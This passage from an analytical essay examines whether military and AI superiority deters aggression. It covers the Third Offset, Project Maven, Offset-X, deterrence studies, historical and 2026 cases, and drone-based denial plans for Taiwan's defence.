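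Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, judged that the organisational work did not match the talk and that the Third Offset remained substantially a technology strategy, despite official insistence to the contrary. Grant partly accepts this criticism, but he says that an outnumbered force fighting far from home needs some advantage, and he could not see what that would be other than technology.

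### What the Pentagon paid for, and what lasted

The Pentagon asked for little money for a strategy meant to prevent a war between great powers. Its 2017 request for the Third Offset was $3.6 billion, about 0.6 percent of the $582.7 billion total in the Department of Defense's *The 2017 Defense Posture Statement*. The Diplomat's *New US Defense Budget* (2016) breaks down part of the five-year plan: $3 billion each for overcoming Chinese and Russian defences, for undersea warfare and for human-machine teaming, and $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic warfare. Only about a sixth of the Third Offset money was therefore for human-machine teaming, which Work talked about most. CSBA's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President* uses a stricter count and finds only about $1 billion going to the few categories central to the strategy.

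Work said he had deliberately spread the money thinly. His team paid for many demonstrations without budgeting for what would follow, so that the next administration could pick the ones it wanted. This left each project dependent on officials who had not started it. The "Third Offset" label soon fell out of use. Grant recalls that Work had trouble interesting the department in cheap autonomous systems, which he thought were the only affordable way to deliver precise strikes in large numbers. The Pentagon made a large commitment to them only in 2023, with the Replicator programme.

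Project Maven was the clearest success. Grant says that the Pentagon's AI projects had mostly been "hobby projects", and that officers struggled to imagine what AI would do for them. His panel's working group met every two weeks next to Work's office to look for ideas that deserved the deputy secretary's support, and Maven was one. In April 2017 Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo that ordered a new team to apply computer vision to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, where analysts had far more footage than they could watch. The team had to label data, acquire or adapt algorithms, find the computing power, add the results to existing military systems in 90-day sprints, and report to Work every month.

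The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Maven started with six people and that its technology was soon in use against Islamic State, whereas most weapons programmes take years or decades to reach the field. By fiscal year 2020, Maven was allotted $221 million, according to a Department of Defense budget document. It had a narrow task, users who badly needed help and a senior official who kept asking about it. Most of the Third Offset's other ideas lacked at least one of these. But Maven's early success is weak evidence about great-power deterrence, since Islamic State had no air force and no comparable network.

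The Third Offset influenced what the armed forces planned more than what they bought. RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* credits it with shaping the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which shifted the Pentagon's focus from terrorism to China and Russia. Grant and Bajraktari also trace later plans to it, including the army's and marines' concepts for fighting in small, dispersed units and the effort to link every sensor to every weapon. Both men worked on the Third Offset, so they have reason to judge it favorably.

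They also think the war in Ukraine has confirmed much of what Work expected from drones and autonomy. The war may well have confirmed his forecast about technology, but it is poor evidence for an offset, because an offset requires an advantage the other side lacks, and Russia now has drone units that Grant considers very good.

### Offset-X

Bajraktari now runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, with Work on its board of advisers. In 2022 it proposed a successor called Offset-X, which recommended dispersed forces linked by networks, closer teamwork between people and machines, and better software than China's. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, September 2025) revises the plan. It opens with a fictional American defeat in a war over Taiwan in 2027.

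Lyons and colleagues consider four strategies. They say that the United States can no longer beat every possible combination of rivals, that overmatch against each rival separately is now unattainable, and that withdrawal would invite aggression. That leaves an offset aimed at China's particular weaknesses. This goal is more modest than Work's, although later in the same document they promise to "maintain U.S. warfighting overmatch". It also fits Schmidt's opposition to seeking dominance through superintelligence.

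The new offset would combine sensors, AI and autonomous weapons, so that American forces could see, decide and strike faster than China's. Bajraktari told Manea that it needs no new technological revolution because the Third Offset had already picked the right technologies. He thinks the job now is to field them in large numbers, because credible deterrence depends on "demonstrated capability, not just concepts". Lyons and colleagues therefore want each armed service to spend at least 20 percent of its procurement budget on fast-improving technologies. They would also set aside another 1 percent of the whole defence budget for innovation and judge new weapons partly by how quickly factories could make more of them.

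Lyons and colleagues also propose "dynamic deterrence", keeping many cheap autonomous vehicles permanently near Chinese forces. These would reassure allies and let American engineers learn from daily encounters. They would also solve part of the visibility problem, since Beijing could hardly overlook a constant presence. Lyons and colleagues admit that this presence would raise the risk of miscalculation but judge the benefits worth it. They do not explain why American engineers would learn more than Chinese engineers, who would be learning from the same encounters.

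### What today's argument inherits, and what is new

Like Work's argument, the case for frontier labs working with democratic militaries rests on the idea that a clear technological lead produces superior forces, which discourage attack. But Cold War planners began each offset with a military problem, such as the waves of tanks behind the Soviet front, and then looked for a technology to solve it. Work admitted that he did not know where the Third Offset would lead, because it had to address two great-power rivals instead of one. Amodei departs further from the Cold War approach. He starts with a technology and expects military uses to follow in almost every field.

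Amodei also wants more from a lead than Work did. Work accepted nuclear parity and sought superiority only in conventional war, so that neither side would fear for its survival. If nuclear weapons would not reliably protect a country far behind in AI, as Amodei suspects, a large enough lead would upset the nuclear balance Work relied on.

The technology has changed as well. The Department of Defense reported in 2017 that Maven's immediate task was to recognise 38 classes of objects, and the project's chief described an algorithm as about 75 lines of code inside a larger system. Extending such a system to a new job meant labelling new data and training it again. A frontier model can take on many jobs without retraining, so far more of a military can use it. This range of uses also makes its effect on a particular battle harder to estimate than the effect of a missile that hits tanks.

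Private companies own the frontier AI models. The government had paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, as CNA notes, and could largely decide who received it. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) reports that Hagel had already conceded that the Pentagon did not dominate the technologies it hoped to exploit. He and Work still expected to draw on a broad commercial market. A few frontier labs have much more bargaining power than companies in such a market. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms, a kind of dispute that Brown and Perry did not have with DARPA.

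Commercial technology is also available to rivals. Work expected "fast followers" to soon copy whatever the United States did, and said he did not mind as long as the United States stayed ahead. He planned for this in stages, fielding some technologies within five years and others in the 2020s, and doing research for the 2030s. In remarks published by NDU Press (2017), he warned that adding autonomy once would not bring another 40 years of advantage. Hasik doubted that AI and autonomy would give the United States any enduring advantage, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that no new offset can last.

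The second offset took nine years to get from DARPA's study to a demonstration, and nine more to reach combat in the Gulf War. The Pentagon could take that long because the Soviet Union could not easily copy the microelectronics. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier, so a lead in AI may give the armed forces much less time.

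## Has military superiority deterred in the past?

The second premise, that superior forces deter aggression, is hard to test because a government that decides against attacking rarely records why. If a year passes without an invasion of Taiwan, the reason may be American strength, the damage a war would cause, or China's lack of interest in starting one. Failures of deterrence are much easier to find because they result in wars.

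### Counting wars that did not happen

Many researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying crises in which one state openly threatened a second and a third warned the first not to attack. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, compiled 54 such crises between 1900 and 1980. They later expanded the list to 58 and judged that deterrence had succeeded in 34 of them, or almost 60 percent. In 1990, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same material and accepted only ten cases as real attempts at deterrence. At most two of those had succeeded.

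The two teams agreed on what deterrence meant but, as Fearon (2002) recounts in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, disagreed about how to tell what governments intended. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that the attacker seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to fight. The only robust success they found was an American warning that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, but Washington had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to use force.

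Fearon (1994) thinks both teams overlooked how a crisis comes about. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* models it in four steps. A challenger decides whether to threaten, and the defender decides whether to mobilise in reply. The challenger then acts or backs off, and if it acts, the defender fights or gives way. Leaders who back down after a show of force are hurt politically at home. If each side knew exactly how willing the other was to fight, a challenger that expected resistance and did not want a war would never make the threat. Every challenger that did make one would therefore be ready for war, and a deterrent warning would always fail. Warnings can work in a crisis only because some challengers are unsure what the defender will do.

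This produces a selection effect. In an invented example, 100 governments each want part of a neighbour's land. If the defender obviously cares about the land, only 10 governments make a threat. Those 10 are the most determined, so a warning turns back just 3, and 7 attack. If the defender's interest looks doubtful, 60 governments make a threat, a warning turns back 30, and 30 attack. A researcher who looked only at crises would find that warnings worked 30% of the time for the committed defender and 50% of the time for the doubtful one, although the committed defender suffered 7 attacks and the doubtful one 30.

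Lebow and Stein kept only the crises in which both sides clearly meant what they said. Fearon argues that deterrence is most likely to fail in such crises, so the low success rate Lebow and Stein found is weak evidence of how often threats prevent attacks in general.

Military strength distorts the figures in a different way. When a defender is visibly stronger, challengers tend to pick quarrels over things it may not care about, and they often back off if it shows that it does. Strong defenders should therefore win more crises, but partly because of which quarrels challengers choose rather than as a direct result of strength. Fearon reanalysed the 58 crises, and they fitted his predictions well except on one variable.

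Crisis studies give only indirect evidence about general deterrence. They may well understate how much military superiority deters, because the governments it discourages most never start a crisis.

### Local forces and the hope of a quick victory

John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) compares decisions to attack or hold back in twentieth-century conventional conflicts, focusing on how the attacker planned to win. An attacker can try to wear down the defender's army in a war of attrition, or seize a limited piece of territory by surprise and then defend it. It can also attempt a blitzkrieg, in which armoured forces break through at one point and drive deep into the rear until the defence collapses. Mearsheimer argues that deterrence usually holds if leaders expect a war of attrition, and is most likely to fail if they believe a blitzkrieg will bring a quick victory with few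 losses.

Germany's decision to attack France is his best-known example. Hitler wanted to attack in the autumn of 1939, but his generals resisted because their plan promised only a partial victory followed by a long war. They became much more willing in early 1940, after adopting a plan to send most of their tanks through the Ardennes forest. The two sides' equipment had not changed much in those months, but the Germans had found a way to win quickly against an enemy whose tanks were at least as good as theirs.

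A historian who knows how a war turned out can easily find signs in the attacker's papers that its leaders were confident, so case studies like Mearsheimer's need checking against larger samples, such as Huth and Russett's 54 crises. In that sample, deterrence succeeded more often if the defender had close economic and political ties with the threatened state and if the local military balance favoured the defender. The overall strategic balance made no systematic difference, nor did nuclear weapons, a formal alliance or the defender's firmness in earlier crises. Of the four measures of military capability that Huth and Russett tested, existing local forces had by far the strongest relationship with success.

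Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, used the larger set of 58 crises and came closer to Mearsheimer's idea. He estimated how much each factor changed the probability of success, and found that deterrence was more likely to succeed if the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. In diplomacy, defenders did best by reciprocating the attacker's moves, while a record of either caving in or refusing all compromise made failure more likely. This suggests that a strong defender can undermine its own deterrent by relying on strength alone.

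The finding about overall strength is less secure. Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalysed Huth's data with a statistical model in which each side anticipates the other's choices, and found that the long-term balance of forces, nuclear weapons and alliances did affect the outcome. Vesna Danilovic's *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence* covers crises from 1895 to 1985 and treats compromise as a separate outcome, between success and failure. Only compromise was strongly associated with the balance of power. If that is right, superior strength may lead to a compromise more often than it makes the attacker back down completely.

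All these samples are small. Huth and Russett noted that leaving out Vietnam alone would have markedly raised the estimated chance of success for much stronger defenders. They excluded the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and the Falkland Islands in 1982 because the United States and Britain had given no open warning. Their results therefore apply to defenders who make threats, not to those who rely on an attacker to notice their strength.

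### Why strong states' demands often fail

Superiority has a worse record in compelling other states than in deterring them. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them (41 percent), and threats from stronger states succeeded less often than threats from weaker ones.

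| Threatening state | Threats | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 59 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 28 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 | 46% |
| Mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 81 | 50% |
| Made no such display | 48 | 6 | 13% |

Sechser warns that these simple comparisons cannot replace an analysis that controls for other factors. Selection may explain part of the pattern, because a weak state probably makes a demand only if it has good reason to expect agreement, while a strong state can risk making demands that will probably fail. Still, the pattern contrasts sharply with deterrence, where Huth and others found that a defender's threats worked better as its military capabilities grew.

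*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) offers an explanation. A government that gives in to one demand may gain a reputation for weakness and so invite more. The state making the demand could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much their targets worry about reputation, so they offer too little.

His example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted land near Leningrad and a naval base, and it offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland had fewer than four million people and no realistic hope of defeating the Red Army, but it refused because its leaders feared that further demands would follow. The Soviet Union invaded that November and eventually took more territory than it had asked for, but it suffered very heavy casualties. Its superiority won the war, but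 had not persuaded Finland to accept its demands beforehand. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* adds that greater power can weaken a state's threats because it makes the state's promises of restraint harder to believe.

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear superiority is an exception. In a 2013 study of 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. In the same journal issue, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reported that nuclear states were no more successful than others at compellent threats, even against opponents with smaller arsenals or none. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, they used the set of 210 threats and counted a threat as successful only if the target complied before the other side had to use force. In *Standoffs*, a chapter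 of a later book, they add that leaders often passed up chances to exploit their nuclear arsenals, even at the risk of political defeat.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig counted a crisis as a win for whichever side got what it wanted, including a state defending the status quo, while Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change. Nuclear superiority might help a state resist demands without helping it get its own demands met.

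Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 percent of the time. Much like Fearon, they reason that if the weaker side knew about the stronger side's arsenal and entered the crisis anyway, it has already allowed for the danger. A large nuclear advantage should therefore help mainly if the weaker side had not taken it into account beforehand.

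The poor record of compellence is awkward for Amodei's entente, which depends on it to make autocracies give up competing.

### What attackers expected, from 1941 to 2022

Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 even though the American economy was several times larger. Japan's leaders did not expect to win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the raid on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister he could promise success for six months or a year but had no confidence about what would come after. Japan planned to cripple the American fleet, seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia and fortify a ring of islands before the United States could turn its industry to building ships and aircraft.

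Jervis recounts that many in Tokyo also thought Americans cared too little about East Asia to fight an all-out war. Holding back seemed intolerable, because an American oil embargo would have left the Japanese navy short of fuel within about two years. The United States had an enormous advantage in potential strength, but Japan was stronger in the western Pacific during the months its plan depended on.

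Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that Israel was stronger. Israel had beaten it in six days in 1967, and President Anwar Sadat did not expect to win back the Sinai peninsula by force. His army planned to cross the Suez Canal, take a narrow strip on the far bank and stay within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles, which would make it hard for the Israeli air force to strike. Sadat hoped the shock of the attack would bring in the superpowers and restart diplomacy.

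Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons to counter Israel's air power, such as long-range bombers. It correctly judged that Israel would win a full-scale war, but Sadat was planning a smaller one. After Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal, Israel recovered, crossed the canal in turn and surrounded an Egyptian army. Egypt still regained all of Sinai by treaty within nine years. An attacker who accepts a rival's superiority can sometimes design a war in which that superiority matters less, particularly if the attacker wants the land more than the defender does.

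When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces overran the country in about two days, while the troops that could have stopped them were thousands of miles away. A week before the invasion, Saddam Hussein had told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He therefore expected a quick conquest and a weak response. Fearon suggests that the war arguably grew out of the failure to issue a serious warning on Kuwait's behalf.

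The United States then sent troops to protect Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did not invade it. Deterrence may have worked, but it is not clear that Saddam ever planned to go beyond Kuwait. The coalition then assembled an overwhelming force across the border and demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Iraq refused, and the coalition drove its army out. American superiority was much the same throughout, but there was no deterrent in place before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the one protecting Saudi Arabia may have worked, and the explicit threat meant to make Iraq withdraw failed.

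NATO's second offset is the most encouraging case for people who want a technological lead. Soviet plans for a war in Europe depended on winning before reinforcements could cross the Atlantic. Assault Breaker threatened the later waves of tanks, which put at risk the quick victory that Mearsheimer and Huth consider so important. Marshal Ogarkov's reaction shows that at least some Soviet commanders believed it could work.

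It is much harder to show that Assault Breaker prevented an attack. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe in the 1980s, but it had not done so in the previous three decades either, when NATO lacked such weapons. Throughout that time, nuclear weapons made a European war extremely dangerous for both sides. Soviet leaders may also not have wanted one, since they already controlled Eastern Europe and had a lot to lose. The second offset probably made a conventional attack look worse to Soviet planners, but nobody knows whether they would otherwise have recommended one.

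Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a clearer failure of deterrence. NATO's members together were far stronger than Russia, but President Biden had said in December that he was not considering sending American troops to Ukraine. Western governments relied mainly on threats of sanctions. Russia had built up large foreign reserves to withstand sanctions and did not expect the West to freeze about half of that money.

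Russian leaders also expected to take Kyiv within days because they thought the government would flee and the army would not fight for long. Ukraine was able to deny them a quick victory, but they did not believe it. In terms of the attacker's formula, they overestimated their chance of success, underestimated their losses, and valued control of Ukraine very highly. Yet Russia has not invaded Poland or Romania, although much of the military aid to Ukraine has crossed their borders. NATO's strength, its nuclear weapons and its promise to defend its members probably all contribute to that restraint, and their effects are hard to separate.

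### The 2026 war with Iran

The war between the United States and Iran is the most recent large test of what superior forces can achieve. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran together on February 28, 2026. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders.

The main fighting lasted 39 days, until April 8. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) counts more than 13,000 American strikes, with AI helping to process targets. In reply, Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It also blocked nearly all traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

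American superiority was very effective at destroying targets. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had listed the aims as eliminating Iran's air force and navy, severely reducing its ability to launch missiles, and destroying its missile and drone factories. Froman, in *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*, judges that by October the campaign had achieved much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Was It Worth It?* judges the war against broader aims, including regime change and an end to Iran's support for armed groups abroad, and finds that the United States achieved none of them. It also states that most of Iran's missiles and drones survived.

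The two verdicts differ partly because destroying a country's forces is different from compelling its government to change policy. The United States could sink Iran's navy without Iran's cooperation, but it needed Iran's government to agree to end support for foreign militias or stop attacks on shipping. In June the two governments signed a memorandum in which the United States promised sanctions relief, access to frozen money and a $300 billion reconstruction fund. Iran promised free passage through the strait for only 60 days. Although Iran was the weaker side, it had used its control of the strait to obtain these concessions.

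By August the agreement had expired and the conflict had settled into a standoff over Hormuz, as *The Iran peace deal expires* (MacCammon, 2026) describes. On December 4, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. American forces were blockading Iranian ports and had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out of the Gulf. More than nine months after the first strikes, both governments were still trying to compel each other.

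American strength also failed to deter Iran from retaliating. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, trace Iran's approach to a 2005 doctrine called mosaic defence, which spread command among many units so they could keep fighting if top leaders died. Iran planned to survive, strike the Gulf states and use Hormuz to raise the cost of the war until Washington lost the will to continue.

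A government that has just lost its supreme leader to an air strike also has little to gain from restraint. In the formula, the value of holding back had fallen so far that retaliating could look better, even if it brought heavy losses. The threat of more bombing could do little to deter leaders who expected more bombing anyway.

Shuker and Milburn report that American planners underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Two officials familiar with the planning thought the administration could probably have prevented the closure by placing naval forces there from the start. If they were right, the case fits Huth and Russett's finding about local forces, because the United States had overwhelming strength in the region but too little in the strait, where Iran could do the most harm.

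But the war is weak evidence about whether superiority deters a first attack, because the United States and Israel attacked first. If deterrence failed at the start of the war, it was Iran's. Iran could punish an attacker by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which American officers had regarded as a major risk for decades, and the United States attacked anyway.

Iran had also been able to threaten the strait for many years before 2026 but had not closed it. American naval power may have been one reason, though Iran also relied on the strait for its own oil exports. The events after February 28 cannot show which mattered more, because the war had by then changed Iran's choices.

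Using superior forces can weaken deterrence elsewhere. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and over half of its prewar stock of Patriot interceptors, which could take up to six years to replace. Froman notes that these losses make it harder to maintain American strength in the Indo-Pacific. He also says that bases Gulf states had accepted for their protection became targets. Chinese planners may have learned from the war that American strikes are formidable and that the United States has fewer missiles left.

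### Which kinds of superiority deter

The evidence for deterrence is strongest for forces that are already near the threatened territory and can stop an attacker from winning quickly. Part of their effect might come from what they signal, since a government that stations troops abroad presumably cares about the place. Tripwire forces help separate the two explanations because they are too small to stop or seriously slow an invasion. They are meant to make intervention more likely, since an attacker would have to kill the protector's soldiers. *The Truth About Tripwires*, a 2021 study by Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, finds that such deployments do not deter if they leave the local military balance unchanged. The risk of killing the protector's soldiers is apparently not enough to deter an attacker unless those soldiers can also affect the battle.

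The evidence that overall superiority deters is weaker and more disputed. Superiority may discourage many governments from starting a crisis at all, an effect that the crisis studies would miss, and Signorino and Tarar's results suggest that it matters within crises too. But Japan and Egypt both attacked stronger opponents, planning wars that would end, or achieve enough, before the other side's full strength arrived. Russia thought it could do the same against a country that NATO had not promised to defend.

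The second premise is therefore too broad as Amodei and Karp use it. A lead in AI could help deter an invasion if it gave the defender more ways to destroy the invading force in the first days, and if the attacker knew this before deciding. A lead that mainly brought better weapons or faster production a year into the war would resemble the American advantage over Japan in 1941, which did not deter Japan from attacking.

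## Drones, autonomy and the defence of Taiwan

Taiwan is the clearest case in which a lead in AI could help stop an invading force in the first days of a war. An invading army would have to cross the sea, and the defenders could attack it on the way with large numbers of cheap, expendable uncrewed systems that navigate, coordinate or find targets with little human piloting, an approach known as autonomous mass. Since 2023 American and Taiwanese officials have built plans and budgets around this idea, but they have fielded far fewer systems than they promised.

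### Why an invasion fleet is vulnerable

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a transport ship needs several hours to cross it. *Drone Swarms and Amphibious Operations* (Kallenborn, 2023) points out that China would almost certainly need an occupying force to annex Taiwan. That force would have to cross the strait. Aircraft could carry some of the troops, but not the tanks, fuel and ammunition for a long campaign. Few Taiwanese beaches suit a large landing, and rough seas make the strait dangerous for small landing craft during much of the year. China's navy also has too few landing ships to carry such a force, so it would depend partly on civilian ferries, which lack a warship's defences.

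The defenders could defeat an invasion by stopping enough transports, without destroying the whole Chinese navy. Troops who have landed need constant deliveries, and without them the first wave may run out of ammunition before it can take Taipei. Transports are large, slow and hard to hide on open water. Russia's army drove into Ukraine by many roads in 2022, so Ukraine had no comparable bottleneck to attack.

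If Chinese leaders expected to lose a large share of their transports, they could not count on the quick victory that tempts attackers in Mearsheimer's and Huth's studies.

### The hellscape concept

In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones would make life "utterly miserable for a month" for the Chinese forces, which would give him time to bring in everything else. Under this plan the drones only have to delay the invasion, while submarines, bombers and warships would do much of the sinking.

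Paparo said the capabilities he had in mind were classified. The fullest public version of the concept is *Hellscape for Taiwan*, which Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in February 2026. They designed it for Taiwan's own forces because they think outside help might come late, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. They also assume that China would bombard the island before landing. According to Fang (2026), they want Taiwan's forces to focus on surviving the bombardment with weapons left to use when the invasion ships set out.

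Breaking Defense's *Taiwan should create drone swarm ‘asymmetric hellscape’ to blunt Chinese invasion* (2026) describes the plan's four layers, which reach 80 km out to sea:

| Distance from shore | Target | Main weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 40–80 km | The fleet in transit | Longer-range drones in the air, on the water and below it; decoys; anti-ship missiles |
| 5–40 km | Landing craft bringing troops in from the larger ships | Minefields, with drones and missiles to hit ships as they clear a path |
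| 0–5 km | Craft on their final approach | Short-range weapons and small attack drones |
| The beaches | Troops coming ashore | Short-range weapons and small attack drones |

In the outer layer, missiles, drones and decoys would arrive together, and Chinese crews would have so little time to tell them apart that they would have to shoot at everything. Once they had used up their interceptors, the next attack would meet much weaker defences. Close to shore, jamming could cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to the target.

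Ukraine has tried a version of this at sea. The country had almost no navy left after the first weeks of the war, but CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) credits Ukraine's explosive drone boats and anti-ship missiles with denying Russia control over parts of the Black Sea. In February 2024 drone boats sank the *Caesar Kunikov*, a landing ship of the kind an invasion needs. Russia moved much of its fleet from Sevastopol to a port farther from the Ukrainian coast.

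Ukraine's Black Sea campaign is good evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons can sink warships and change how admirals use them. But Ukraine hunted ships a few at a time over many months, whereas a Chinese invasion fleet would cross together, with escorts, helicopters and aircraft looking for drone boats. The Russian navy also pulled back only after losing ships, so the campaign shows that denial can work during a war, but not that the prospect of it would have prevented one.

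### From drones launched to ships stopped

A short calculation with invented figures illustrates why the number of drones matters so much.

Suppose the defenders launch 1,000 drones at a fleet and 60% of them arrive. The rest break down, get lost or are jammed. The fleet can shoot down 480 drones before it runs out of ammunition. Half of the drones that get through hit a transport, and it takes four hits to stop one.

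ships stopped = (launched × share arriving − shot down) × hit rate ÷ hits per ship

= (1,000 × 0.6 − 480) × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 15

| Case | Launched | Arriving | Shot down | Hits | Transports stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small raid | 800 | 480 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting case | 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 60 | 15 |
| Twice as many drones | 2,000 | 1,200 | 480 | 360 | 90 |
| Twice as many, but heavier jamming (30% arrive) | 2,000 | 600 | 480 | 60 | 15 |
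| Twice as many, but the fleet can shoot down twice as many | 2,000 | 1,200 | 960 | 120 | 30 |

A raid of 800 drones stops no ships. Doubling a raid from 1,000 to 2,000 drones stops six times as many ships, because the fleet uses up its ammunition on the first 480. Planners call this saturation, and it makes a force of thousands far more effective than a force of hundreds.

Heavier jamming cancels the entire benefit of the second thousand drones, but autonomy that keeps drones on course without a radio link or satellite navigation would restore it. Coordination also helps, because the formula assumes that hits are spread evenly. If the drones cannot divide up the targets, ten might attack one ferry and none the next. And if the fleet is limited by its rate of fire rather than its ammunition, the drones need to arrive at the same time.

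A Chinese planner could not know most of these quantities before a war. Defensible estimates of transport losses might range from almost none to 90, depending on the planner's optimism.

### What wargames have found

The best-known public wargame of an invasion is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They set the invasion in 2026 and ran the game 24 times under different assumptions. China won when Taiwan fought alone, but in most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing and lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of personnel.

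The defence depended on Taiwan's army holding out, on American use of bases in Japan, and on a large supply of missiles that could sink ships from outside the range of Chinese air defences. American players used up the most useful of these, a stealthy bomber-launched missile, in about the first week. So denial worked in most of these games without a hellscape, but with terrible losses.

Drones could help with that shortage by replacing some of the missiles, or by finding the transports so that the missiles go to the right ships. According to CNAS, a 2020 RAND report called the second job key to defeating an invasion and estimated that it would take hundreds of cheap networked drones. Kallenborn likewise cites RAND wargames suggesting that drone swarms could be decisive.

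CNAS ran the tabletop exercise that informed *Swarms over the Strait* to invent ways of using drones, not to estimate who would win. The organisers still concluded that if China had invaded at the time, it would have been better placed than Taiwan or the United States to benefit from drones.

Wargames are more useful for finding out which assumptions change the result than for estimating the probability of winning a war, because the share of games each side wins depends on the hit rates the designers choose and the players' plans. The CSIS games suggest that American participation and the supply of anti-ship weapons are two of the most important assumptions.

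### What the United States has delivered

Replicator was the Pentagon's first major attempt to buy autonomous systems in large numbers. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 as a way to overcome China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces". The goal was to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) cites a former defence official who put the number fielded by the deadline in the hundreds.

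The exact total is classified. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that supporters valued Replicator mostly for changing how the Pentagon buys such systems, which may prove important. But an invasion in late 2025 would have faced hundreds of drones, and those drones might have stopped very few ships if the fleet's defences were similar to those in the calculation above.

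The Pentagon then reorganised the effort more than once. It dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved the work to a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which began with $225.9 million, Puresource News reports. According to the website Konrad Defense, the group concentrates on larger, longer-range attack drones for the Pacific. In September 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. He said the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

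The new command will not be ready for some time. A November 30 memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, set deadlines of January 7 for choosing its first commander and October 1, 2027 for an initial capability. Congress also has to pass legislation to create the command.

A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small attack drones in bulk. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan, which was to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years, in four rounds. In the first round, twelve companies would make a total of 30,000 drones at $5,000 per drone. By the last round, five companies would make a total of 150,000 at $2,300 per drone.

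The target has since shrunk. In early 2026, the Pentagon told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it intended to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the first competition led to orders for about 30,000 and that after the second, in September, officials planned to buy about 60,000 more. Oral (2026), in *Pentagon’un 1,1 milyar dolarlık dron hesabı tutmadı*, puts Ukraine's production of small piloted attack drones at 6 to 7 million in 2026 alone.

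Most of the systems that reached American forces in 2026 went to the Middle East, where they were urgently needed for the war with Iran. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, over 1,300 one-way attack drones, and more than 100 surface and underwater vessels. The Pentagon says it will now rapidly expand deliveries to the Pacific.

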